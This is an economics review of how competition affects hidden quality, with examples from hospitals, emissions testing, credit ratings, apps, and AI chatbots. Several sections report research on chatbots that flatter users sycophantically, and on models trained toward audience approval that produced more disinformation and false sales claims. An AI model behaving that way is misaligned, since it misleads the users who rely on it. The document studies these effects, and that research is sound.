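In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980, revised version 1983), Shapiro derives the same relationship from a fuller model of prices. The premium for quality equals its extra cost multiplied by r/(1 − γ), where γ is the chance that buyers fail to observe the true quality, so 1 − γ corresponds to q. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

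The required profit of $100 is based on every user leaving after a scandal. If only a fifth leave, perhaps because the others never hear of it, the required profit rises to $500. Slow discovery also raises it, because the maker keeps the savings for longer.

The number of firms may also affect q. Klein and Leffler note that when customers communicate imperfectly, a larger firm has less to gain from cheating, because the friends and relatives a customer tells are more likely to be its customers too. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users also faces more crises that it could mishandle, and journalists watch it more closely. Suppose the chance of discovery is proportional to a firm's size. If ten equal firms replaced one large one, q could fall from 10% to 1% for each of them, and the profit needed per user would rise from $10 to $100. Entry would then make reputation a weaker deterrent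 even if profit margins stayed the same.

A minimum quality standard, by contrast, reduces Δ because it limits how far a firm can cut quality. If a rule preserved half of the safeguard in the example, the saving from cheating would fall to $5 and the profit needed at q = 1% would fall to $50. Shapiro shows that people who want high quality can then buy it for less, while people who preferred the banned product can no longer buy it. An outside audit that users trusted could also help by raising both λ and q.

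### Can the profit margin survive competition?

High profits normally attract new firms, but entry can stop before it eliminates the profit margin that keeps firms honest. Shapiro argues that a newcomer has no reputation, so it must at first sell a good product at the price of a poor one, and its later profits only repay this initial loss. Klein and Leffler add that firms may spend the expected profits on advertising and other assets that they could not resell if they lost their good name.

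In *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, Kranton (2003) argues that rational buyers should often accept a temporary discount from an established firm trying to take customers from its rivals. In the earlier models, buyers refuse such an offer because they take a low price as a sign of poor quality. But a temporary discount changes neither what the firm would save by secretly lowering quality nor the future profit that deters it from doing so.

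Suppose discovery is certain, so that each firm needs a profit of $1 per customer. A firm with 100 customers cuts its price by 50 cents for a year, which costs it $50. If the discount brings in 20 customers who stay, each is worth 50 cents this year and $1 in every later year, or $10.50 in all. Together they are worth $210, more than the discount cost, and the firm still has enough future profit at stake to keep its quality high. But every rival has the same reason to cut its price. Once they all expect lower prices in future, the profit at stake is too small to keep them honest, and buyers can no longer trust any of them.

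This happens only if the discount wins enough lasting customers to repay its cost and does not make the firm's sales more erratic. Erratic sales matter because a firm is most tempted to cheat in an unusually good year, when it has many customers to exploit and expects fewer later. In Kranton's formula, the profit needed is r × Δ times the ratio of the firm's best possible market share to its average share. In the example above, a firm that has twice its usual number of customers in its best year therefore needs a profit of $2 per customer.

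Firms could avoid this outcome by punishing anyone who cuts prices, or by limiting competition in other ways. Kranton describes medieval guilds that restricted entry and output while also inspecting quality. German butchers' guilds banned worm-eaten meat in sausages, and guilds in general forbade work after nightfall and limited the number of apprentices. Kranton's argument might justify such restrictions, but customers pay higher prices because of them, and a guild can restrict output while doing little to protect quality.

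A generous free plan works like a discount for chatbots, and its effect depends on whether the users it attracts stay. If people keep several chatbots and switch freely between them, as many respondents to *Beyond Benchmarks* did, the plan may bring only a temporary gain. Makers then have less reason to compete away future profits, though more erratic demand raises the profit they need. If saved conversations and personal memory tie users to one product, winning them early is worth more, and Kranton's problem becomes more likely. A maker that loses money today could still protect its reputation if it expects large enough profits later.

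Some competition may be better than none. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, points out that Kranton assumes a firm earns nothing once it loses its good reputation. A monopolist in that position still has customers because they have no alternative. A firm's incentive to stay honest depends on the difference between its profit with a good reputation and its profit with a bad one, and rivals reduce both profits.

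Suppose a company cheats unless this difference is at least $1 per customer each year. A monopolist earns $8 with a good name and $7.50 after a scandal, so it would lose only 50 cents and it cheats. With one rival, it earns $5 with a good name and $1 with a bad one, so it stays honest to avoid losing $4. With many rivals, it earns at most 50 cents, so it cheats again. These figures are invented, but Bar-Isaac finds in a full model of competition that the incentive to stay honest also rises and then falls as rivals are added. Hidden safety could therefore improve when a dominant chatbot gets its first rival and worsen when it gets its tenth.

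### When firms pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for a different kind of market. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then decide how much further training to pay for and compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties.

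When the firms do at least some of the training themselves, the total amount of safety data behind each product is:

k = (βbA/s)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the cost of the accidents that more training could prevent, s is the price of a unit of safety data, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grow. Competition affects investment through A, which measures how much a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, because the rivals lose it. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit.

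Adding firms nevertheless reduces the amount each one invests, because each earns less from a smaller market share. In Tsoy's formulas, when β = 1 and products are halfway between unrelated and identical, two competing firms each invest about 15% more than the level that maximises joint profit, and ten firms each invest twice that level. But the joint-profit level is about 60% lower with ten firms than with two, so each of the ten invests a third less than each of the two.

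Firms that invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit may still not be investing too much, because joint profit leaves out harm to customers that the firms don't pay for. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out this harm, though an appendix adds it. The model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, which doesn't fit safeguards that users dislike, such as refusals.

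The provider may invest less in training than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because its training benefits every firm but its fees recover only part of that benefit. If it captures half the gains under a subscription fee, and its data transfer only moderately well to the firms' own tasks (ρ = 0.5 in the model), it chooses about a quarter of the joint-profit-maximising amount. When the firms also invest, they make up the shortfall, which is wasteful but does not reduce safety. Safety falls when the firms leave all the training to the provider.

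All of this depends on firms bearing the losses from accidents. If b is zero, k is zero, and the provider has no reason to pay for extra training either, because no firm would pay more for a safer model. If firms bore the losses from only one accident in a hundred, b would fall to a hundredth of its size, and with β = 1 they would invest a tenth as much. Hidden harms also reduce b, because a firm's reputation doesn't suffer from an accident that nobody traces to its product.

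Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If a regulator only moves existing costs from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety investment stays the same. New liability raises investment when training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it can reduce investment because it makes the whole business less profitable.

The model fits a companion app built on another company's language model better than it fits ChatGPT, whose maker sells directly to the public. It also offers little guidance on competition between companies that make language models. In an extension with several providers, competition between them lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

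### When each result holds

The models differ mainly in who notices poor safety and what happens as a result. They leave out the choice of release date, which can create a separate race between rivals.

| Effect of competition | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Each firm cuts hidden quality more often as rivals enter (Armstrong and Chen) | Most buyers can judge quality, the others all want the same visible thing, and buyers cannot punish a firm later |
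| Each firm cuts it less often, but inattentive buyers still get the poor product (Armstrong and Chen) | The same, except that few buyers can judge quality |
| Services become more addictive (Ichihashi and Kim) | Firms earn money from attention, and users have little to spare |
| Reputation keeps quality high despite entry (Klein and Leffler; Shapiro) | Yearly profit per user is at least r × Δ/q, and newcomers must first earn trust at a loss |
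| Price competition destroys the profit that supports quality (Kranton) | Discounts win lasting customers, and firms cannot punish price-cutters |
| The first few rivals help, and later ones hurt (Bar-Isaac) | A disgraced firm would keep many customers if it had no competitors |
| Firms invest more in safety than their joint profit justifies (Tsoy) | Firms pay for accidents, and safer firms can take business from rivals |

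New rivals could improve a chatbot's data security while weakening its crisis handling. A large data leak often becomes public, and the maker may have to pay for it, so reputation and accident costs both give the maker a reason to be careful. If the chatbot gets worse at noticing distress over months of conversation, few users can tell, and the maker may never have to pay for the harm.

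## What has competition done to hidden quality in other markets?

In economic models, competition lowers hidden quality in some markets and raises it in others. Economists have looked for both effects in hospitals, car inspections, bond ratings and mobile apps. In each case they measured a quality that buyers, or the people a lapse would harm, could hardly judge at the time.

### Shorter waits and more deaths

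Until 1991, local health authorities in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) both paid for hospital care and ran the hospitals. A reform that year turned the authorities and some family doctors into buyers of care and made hospitals compete for their contracts. The buyers had tight budgets and could compare prices and waiting times, but they knew little about the quality of care because the government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999.

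In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) used those death rates to study how heart-attack patients fared between 1991 and 1999. Where hospitals had more rivals nearby, waiting times fell and more heart-attack patients died. The government had promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. In the working-paper version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. That timing makes permanent differences between city and country hospitals a less likely explanation. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better technology, a gain that PA Business (2008), a news service, put at 7%.

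An earlier study, *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000), compared areas with fairly strong and fairly weak competition between hospitals. Death rates in the two groups differed by only about a fifth of the usual spread between hospitals.

One explanation for the result is that the effect of competition on quality depends on what buyers respond to. If competition makes buyers more sensitive to price alone, hospitals cut quality to save money. If it makes buyers more sensitive to both price and quality, quality can rise or fall, and it is more likely to fall when buyers have poor information about it.

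The main weakness of these studies is that they judge hospitals by one emergency condition, heart attacks. An ambulance takes a heart-attack patient to the nearest suitable hospital, so a hospital wins no business by treating heart attacks well. As the 2003 version acknowledges, hospitals may have moved effort to planned operations, which buyers could take elsewhere, and average quality could even have risen. Even then, competition would have drawn effort away from patients who could not shop around.

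### Fixed prices and published death rates

England tried hospital competition again in the 2000s with different rules. The government set a fixed price for each type of treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by being cheaper. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose between at least four or five hospitals. In 2007, a public website began publishing waiting times, infection rates and overall death rates.

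This time, heart-attack deaths fell faster where hospitals had more rivals. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. They measured competition with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares, which is 1 for a lone hospital and 0.25 for four equal ones. A 10% fall in the index lowered the death rate after heart attacks, which averaged 13.2%, by 2.46%, or about a third of a percentage point. The average hospital admitted 361 such patients a year, so it would have had about one fewer death a year. Deaths from other causes also fell, and spending did not rise.

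*Does hospital competition save lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) studied the same reform and also found fewer heart-attack deaths, and the result held under 13 measures of competition. *The impact of competition on management quality* (2015) used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where they expect a close election, which leaves those areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. It found that an extra rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after heart attacks by 9.7%.

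Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, suggest a different reason for the last result. A hospital that is safe from closure may do better because its staff and plans are more stable. They also note that a national programme to improve heart care was cutting deaths in the same years. Gaynor and colleagues tried to rule out the programme's effect by allowing for the new treatments, and this made the estimated benefit of competition larger.

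It is still unclear how competition for planned operations could have helped people who arrived by ambulance. Perhaps managers responded by raising standards throughout the hospital. Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies*, criticizes most studies for treating the hospital as a "black box" and not examining what managers did.

In *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, Propper (2013) credits both fixed prices and better information for the change since the 1990s. Because the government introduced them together, comparing the two periods cannot show which mattered more. Patients seem to have made little direct use of the published figures. According to Bevan and Skellern, they relied on their own experience and on their family doctors, who had no trustworthy figures either. Yet after the reform, hospitals with low death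 rates gained more patients than those with high rates.

Publication may also have improved hospitals by putting pressure on managers, who could lose their jobs if their hospital did badly in the government's yearly assessments. But managers at every hospital faced that threat, so it cannot by itself explain why hospitals with more rivals improved faster.

### Worse hips and knees

Most of these studies measured emergency care, although hospitals were competing for planned operations. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) studied planned operations in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, using records from 2002 to 2011. They counted patients readmitted as emergencies within 28 days, and adjusted for the possibility that sicker patients chose different hospitals after the reform.

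For hip replacements, the reform raised the readmission rate by 0.57 percentage points at a hospital with an average number of rivals, compared with a hospital with none. The rate before the reform was about 5.7%. For knee replacements, the rate rose by 0.30 points, from less than 2%. Heart bypass operations showed no effect.

Moscelli and colleagues suggest that hospitals didn't want the extra patients. They roughly estimate that the fixed price fell short of a hospital's costs by £485 for each hip replacement and £750 for each knee replacement, compared with £370 for each heart bypass. A hospital that loses money on an operation has a reason to let quality slip when patients become freer to choose, since better quality would attract more of them. Consistent with this, waiting times for hip and knee replacements fell less at hospitals with more rivals. These hospitals were therefore not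 sacrificing hidden quality to shorten waits, as hospitals had in the 1990s. The cost figures cover only two years, and they are averages, whereas the theory depends on the cost of treating one more patient.

Hospitals may also have shifted effort towards care whose results the public could see. In the same data, deaths after heart attacks and broken hips fell more where hospitals had more rivals. If patients judged a hospital by its death rates, managers had reason to put emergency care first, even at the expense of planned surgery. Moscelli and colleagues think the lives saved probably outweighed the harm from extra readmissions.

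Neither improvement would have been a reliable sign of quality in the rest of the hospital. Hospitals that did well on hips did only slightly better than others on knees (a correlation of 0.28), and death rates in emergencies were almost useless for predicting how well a hospital did in planned surgery. A chatbot maker under pressure to improve one published safety score could likewise neglect the properties that the score doesn't measure.

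### When the customer wants the lapse

Unlike hospital patients, who want good care, many drivers want a garage that will pass a polluting car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28,001,355 emissions tests that 11,423 private sites in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete on leniency but not on price. They had a financial reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repair business could be worth thousands of dollars.

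Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%, so this is roughly one more pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise fail. If no garage had had a rival within that distance, at least 39,000 more tests would have been failed over the four years. Drivers got the passes they wanted, but the exhaust harmed everyone who breathed it. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which the dirtiest 1% of cars produced a fifth of all emissions, so even a few wrong passes can matter.

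Higher pass rates do not prove cheating, but several comparisons point that way:

- Some sites test only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a police department or a utility, and have no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Owners of luxury cars seldom switch garages. Competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.
- New garages responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. They had few regular customers, and the fixed fee ruled out an introductory discount.

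A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the warnings stored in a car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars but made almost no difference for the newer ones. Making the test harder to cheat seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, even though drivers still wanted to pass.

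Bennett and colleagues accept that their results are not definitive proof of cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. Their comparisons make other explanations less likely, since a difference between neighbourhoods could explain the results only if it affected old cars but not new ones, and public garages but not private fleets. The study also does not show that fewer rivals would always mean cleaner air. Some carmakers, for example, have colluded to limit how well they clean diesel exhaust.

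Credit ratings have a similar conflict. A company that issues bonds usually pays for its own rating and wants a high one, while investors rely on the rating to judge the risk of default. Moody's and S&P long dominated the business, until Fitch gained a substantial share. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded. If bond issuers had just become safer, the ratings should not have become less informative.

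This evidence is weaker than the evidence from garages because Fitch did not gain customers at random, and something else about the industries where it grew could have raised ratings there. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for differences between industries. That would fit the view that agencies protect their reputations even when their customers want higher ratings.

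Competition had mixed effects on government debt ratings between 2000 and 2016, according to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, gained share. Greater pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. The effect of a new rival may therefore depend on which agency it is and how much pressure regulators apply.

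### Apps that collect less when they have rivals

Mobile apps are the clearest counterexample outside hospitals. In *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2019) followed more than 1.5 million apps in Google's Play Store for over two years and sorted them into several thousand small markets. Apps collected more data in markets that a few apps dominated, and apps with larger market shares collected more than their smaller rivals. Competition seems to have protected users' privacy even though few users can tell what happens to their data.

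One possible reason is that data are worth money to the app's maker, much as a parking fee is to a hotel. A maker whose users have few alternatives can collect more data, while one with close rivals has to worry about losing the minority of users who care. Those users can see some of the data collection because Android phones show which permissions an app asks for, such as access to contacts or location, but they can't see what the company does with the data afterwards.

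Cause and effect could also run the other way. An app may collect more data because it has more features, and those features may have made it popular. Kesler and colleagues tried to address this by using changes in competition that the apps had not caused, and they found the same pattern.

Other research on privacy is less favourable to competition. *Competition and Privacy* (2026) disputes claims such as the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 argument that Facebook offered less privacy than it would have had to in a competitive market. It objects that such claims conflict with earlier findings, including Kummer and Schulte's own finding that larger firms collect less sensitive data than smaller ones. The findings may be compatible, because a large company can face many rivals for a particular app, and a dominant app may collect a lot of data that is not especially sensitive.

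### Which of these markets resembles chatbots?

The table sorts the findings by three conditions that could explain why they differ.

| Market | Price | Could buyers see the hidden quality? | Did customers want the lapse? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack care, 1990s | Negotiated | No | No | Deaths rose and waits fell |
| Heart-attack care after 2006 | Fixed | Partly, through published death rates | No | Deaths fell |
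| Hip and knee replacements after 2006 | Fixed, probably below cost | Little | No | Readmissions rose |
| Emissions tests | Fixed | Drivers saw the result, but the state could not easily see cheating | Yes | More cars passed |
| Credit ratings | Set by the agencies | Investors saw the rating, but not how accurate it was | Yes, the companies that paid | Ratings rose and became less accurate, though a later study disputes the cause |
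| Data collection by apps | Often zero | Partly, through permission requests | No | Apps collected less data |

Whether prices are fixed explains the least on its own. England and New York both fixed prices, but competition improved heart-attack care in England and corrupted emissions tests in New York. When firms cannot compete on price, they compete on whatever else wins customers. The hip and knee results add the condition that firms must want more customers at the fixed price.

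The results correspond more closely to whether buyers could see quality, at least where customers disliked the lapse. Under competition, heart-attack care got worse when death rates were secret and better when they were public, and apps behaved better where users could see part of what the apps did. But there are only six cases, and in most of them several conditions changed at once. Laboratory experiments on credence goods can change one condition at a time, though only in simplified markets.

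Restaurant hygiene grades work because diners don't want food poisoning. But publishing every garage's pass rate could help drivers find the most lenient one, just as publishing sycophancy scores could help users find the most sycophantic AI. In New York, a better test curbed leniency, which informing drivers could not have done.

Chatbots fit more than one row of the table. Crisis handling and behaviour in long conversations look most like heart-attack care in the 1990s. Users don't want these safeguards to fail but, like the NHS buyers, they choose by what they can see. Chatbot users are arguably worse placed than NHS patients, who had a family doctor to advise them. Free chatbots also have a fixed price, but the hospital results suggest that a fixed price does little to protect hidden quality while that quality is unpublished. If free users cost more than they bring in, the fixed price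 could even weaken the maker's motive to improve safety, as with hip and knee replacements, unless the maker expects enough of those users to subscribe later.

Sycophancy and refusals are closer to the emissions test, because many users like a chatbot that agrees with them or does what they ask. The comparison is imperfect because a driver whose car wrongly passes harms mostly other people, while a flattered user may be the main victim and might choose differently with better information. Age screening is a closer match. A teenager who wants the adult version of a chatbot hopes for a lenient check, as the driver does, and a company that checks carelessly gains a customer.

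Data handling most resembles the apps, so competition has its best chance of helping there, at least with the part that users can see.

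## What can chatbot users see, and which safety traits do they want?

Chatbot users can see little of how safe a product is, and many dislike some of the safer behaviour they do see. In experiments, people gave lower ratings to chatbots that disagreed with them, but did not consistently reward a chatbot for being more sycophantic than usual. Competition may therefore discourage makers from reducing their chatbots' existing sycophancy more than it encourages them to increase it.

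### Learning from a harm that strikes one user in 100,000

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each year. Someone who knows 100 users has about a 0.1% chance of hearing of a case in a given year, even if every victim talks about it. It would take nearly 700 years for that person to have a 50% chance of hearing of one. If a rival product is twice as risky, the yearly chance is still only 0.2%, so the person will almost certainly hear of no cases from either product.

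A researcher with records on every user would still need a great many of them. To compare two products by counting cases, the number of users needed for each is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks, and 7.85 is the constant for a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. With risks of 1 and 2 in 100,000, n is about 2.4 million users of each product, observed for a year. Those users would produce about 24 cases on one product and 47 on the other. If both risks were a thousand times higher, about 2,400 users of each would be enough.

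This assumes that nothing else causes the same harm. If the harm also happens to 10 people in 100,000 each year for unrelated reasons, the researcher has to distinguish 11 cases in 100,000 from 12, which requires about 18 million users of each product. Suicide and psychosis have many other causes, so a real comparison would probably be closer to this second case.

The maker is in a much better position than any one user to detect harm. A company with 100 million users accumulates 2.4 million years of use in about nine days, so it could compare a new version with the old one within weeks. But it would have to identify cases of harm from its logs, and some people come to harm after closing the app.

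News reports may even mislead users, because they reflect the number of people harmed rather than the rate of harm. For example, a chatbot with 100 million users that harmed 1 in 100,000 of them each year would harm 1,000 people, while a rival with 10 million users and twice the risk would harm 200. Someone who judged the two by the number of news reports would leave the safer one.

### Advice that people cannot check

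Users may also fail to notice a fault that appears every time. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, asked 1,263 people to estimate the number of dots in pictures with an algorithm's help. The algorithm sampled only the edges of each picture, which had fewer dots, so its estimates were far too low. Participants could not verify its quality, and the researchers concluded that algorithmic advice has traits of a credence good.

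Their later version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), focuses more on what helped people learn. Telling participants the right answer after each of the 16 rounds improved their estimates. Explaining how the algorithm worked made them rely on it less but did not improve their estimates. When the algorithm worked well for some pictures but not others, participants who received both the explanation and the right answers relied on it more where it was accurate.

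People can therefore learn to judge advice if they find out afterwards what the right answer was. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, or whether the neighbours are watching them, may never find out. The chatbot also converses fluently, which the dot-counting algorithm did not.

Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers in two stock-forecasting experiments, reported in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*. Participants offered the most for the algorithms' forecasts, even though these were no more accurate than the others.

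### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment, with 801 people, in the version they published in *Science* under the same title.

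Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two original experiments, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. That difference was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale after the live conversations and 0.8 after the imagined quarrels.

The sycophantic replies also made people more confident that they had been right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

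Few participants seem to have recognised the sycophancy, since they called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Yet people can spot the trait when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. People absorbed in their own quarrels may not be looking for it.

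These experiments have two limits as evidence of what users want. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral one, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have wanted only to avoid disapproval. The researchers also measured people's intention to return but didn't track whether they did.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more sycophancy than an ordinary chatbot provides. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic version, or none. Afterwards they chose whether to use the same chatbot for a later decision, and the choice could have real consequences.

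Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this result is weak (p < 0.10).

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's first inclination than one that didn't. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. They found no clear trend towards more sycophantic models over time.

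Even so, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclinations, probably because it gave them useful information as well as agreeing with them. It narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version left the gap about where it would have been without a chatbot, so participants who disliked that version were rejecting a less informative product.

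*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps reconcile these results. It compared an ordinary model with three versions of it, one told to put accuracy before agreement and two told to be more agreeable. The 200 participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week, then rated the accuracy-first version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, all on five-point scales. They rated the two agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one.

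In a separate test, a simulated user argued repeatedly for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most agreeable version 9%. But the people who had discussed policy with the ordinary and most agreeable versions rated them about the same. Ratings after a short chat can therefore fail to reflect a large difference in how a model behaves under pressure.

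The three studies are consistent with the idea that users penalise a chatbot that is less agreeable than they are used to but don't reliably reward one that is more agreeable. If that is right, a maker has little to gain from adding sycophancy to a typical chatbot but may lose users by removing some. A firm with close rivals would find this loss harder to accept than a monopolist.

The pattern might not hold in personal conversations. A quarrel with a friend threatens a person's self-image more than questions about investment or the working week do, so the demand for agreement could be stronger. Users also differ in how they respond to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of online discussions, but also one contributor who credited ChatGPT's validation with improving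 someone's mental health. People who post about the subject are unlikely to be typical users.

Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether participants disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed with them or because its tone was colder. If tone was the problem, a maker could reduce sycophancy with little loss of appeal by having its chatbot disagree more warmly, but this would not help if people dislike disagreement itself.

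Some effects may appear too slowly for users to connect them with the product. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares sycophantic chatbots with neutral and challenging ones, and its title states the main result. Someone who starts to find their friends tiring might conclude that the chatbot is better company and use it more.

### When training rewards approval

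A maker can end up with a less honest product without deciding to build one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They had instructed the models to stay truthful.

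With the second method, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against posts from its untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, where training made posts more popular but cut disinformation from 7.8% to 5.5%.

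Some of the increases are small. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, but the untrained model's rate varied between 1.8% and 2.5% in three runs of the same check. The results also changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined only by traits such as age and income. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

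The simulation shows that rewarding approval can be enough to make a model produce more false claims, even when nobody asks for them. This matters for chatbots because their makers also train them to satisfy users in the moment, as Cheng and colleagues point out. A simulation cannot show how often real people would believe the claims, or whether they would come back after discovering one was false. In El and Zou's test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The training therefore did make the pitches more appealing, but this test did not examine whether the false claims were the reason.

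The simulated audience also couldn't look up facts or remember earlier lies, and no firm stood to lose its reputation or pay damages. In some economic models these forces protect hidden quality, so leaving them out probably makes the outcome look worse. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition between firms either. A monopolist that trained its model on approval could get the same result, though it might feel less pressure to do so.

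### Do users act on safety information?

People respond to information about hidden quality when it is simple, reliable and visible when they choose. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) set up small markets in which customers had a problem that only an expert could diagnose. Without a rule that made experts solve the problem, customers generally approached language models less often than human experts. In some markets, human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its goal, such as maximising their own profit or the combined gain to expert and customer.

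Experts who had chosen a considerate goal for their model took business from selfish experts and from those who used no model, but only when customers could see that goal.

Chatbot users seldom get information this clear. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) examined what OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek published about safety in December 2025. None of the four websites identified who in the company was accountable for responsible AI, and the technical documents gave few details about how the companies protected individual users. Aaronson and Moreno found self-harm policies on every website except xAI's.

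Users could instead ask the chatbot how it handles a crisis. Aaronson and Moreno asked old and new models from each company, but they warn that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about themselves. Even if the reply describes the company's policy well, it may not reliably predict how the chatbot will respond to the fortieth message of a real crisis.

Information that people notice and believe, such as a label, may lower a product's ratings without making its users safer. In their third experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, though an AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but sycophantic replies influenced their judgement just as much.

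Users can often leave a chatbot easily, and most respondents in *Beyond Benchmarks* already used more than one. Using several makes it easier to compare their speed and style, but users still learn little about how each would handle a crisis they have never had.

It also makes reactions to a scandal harder to measure. Someone who loses trust in a chatbot may keep the account for recipes but take private troubles elsewhere, so counts of users or subscribers would miss the change. Better evidence would compare the number and type of conversations each person has with the chatbot and with a rival, before and after an incident. Researchers could make this comparison around events such as OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic update in 2025 or the introduction of stricter rules on companion apps.

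### Unseen, ignored or unwanted

The six properties differ in why users fail to reward them.

| Property | Main obstacle | Basis for this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | Unseen | Crises are too rare for users to compare products |
| Behaviour in long conversations | Unseen | Changes are gradual, and users have no comparison |
| Low sycophancy | Often unwanted, and its absence often unnoticed | Experiments on how people rate chatbots |
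| Age screening | Unseen by most adults, and unwanted by teenagers who want the adult version | Inferred from what each group can observe and gain |
| Data handling | Published policies probably ignored; actual practice unseen | Inferred from what companies publish and users can check |
| Testing before release | Published results probably ignored; the rest unseen | Inferred from how technical the documents are |

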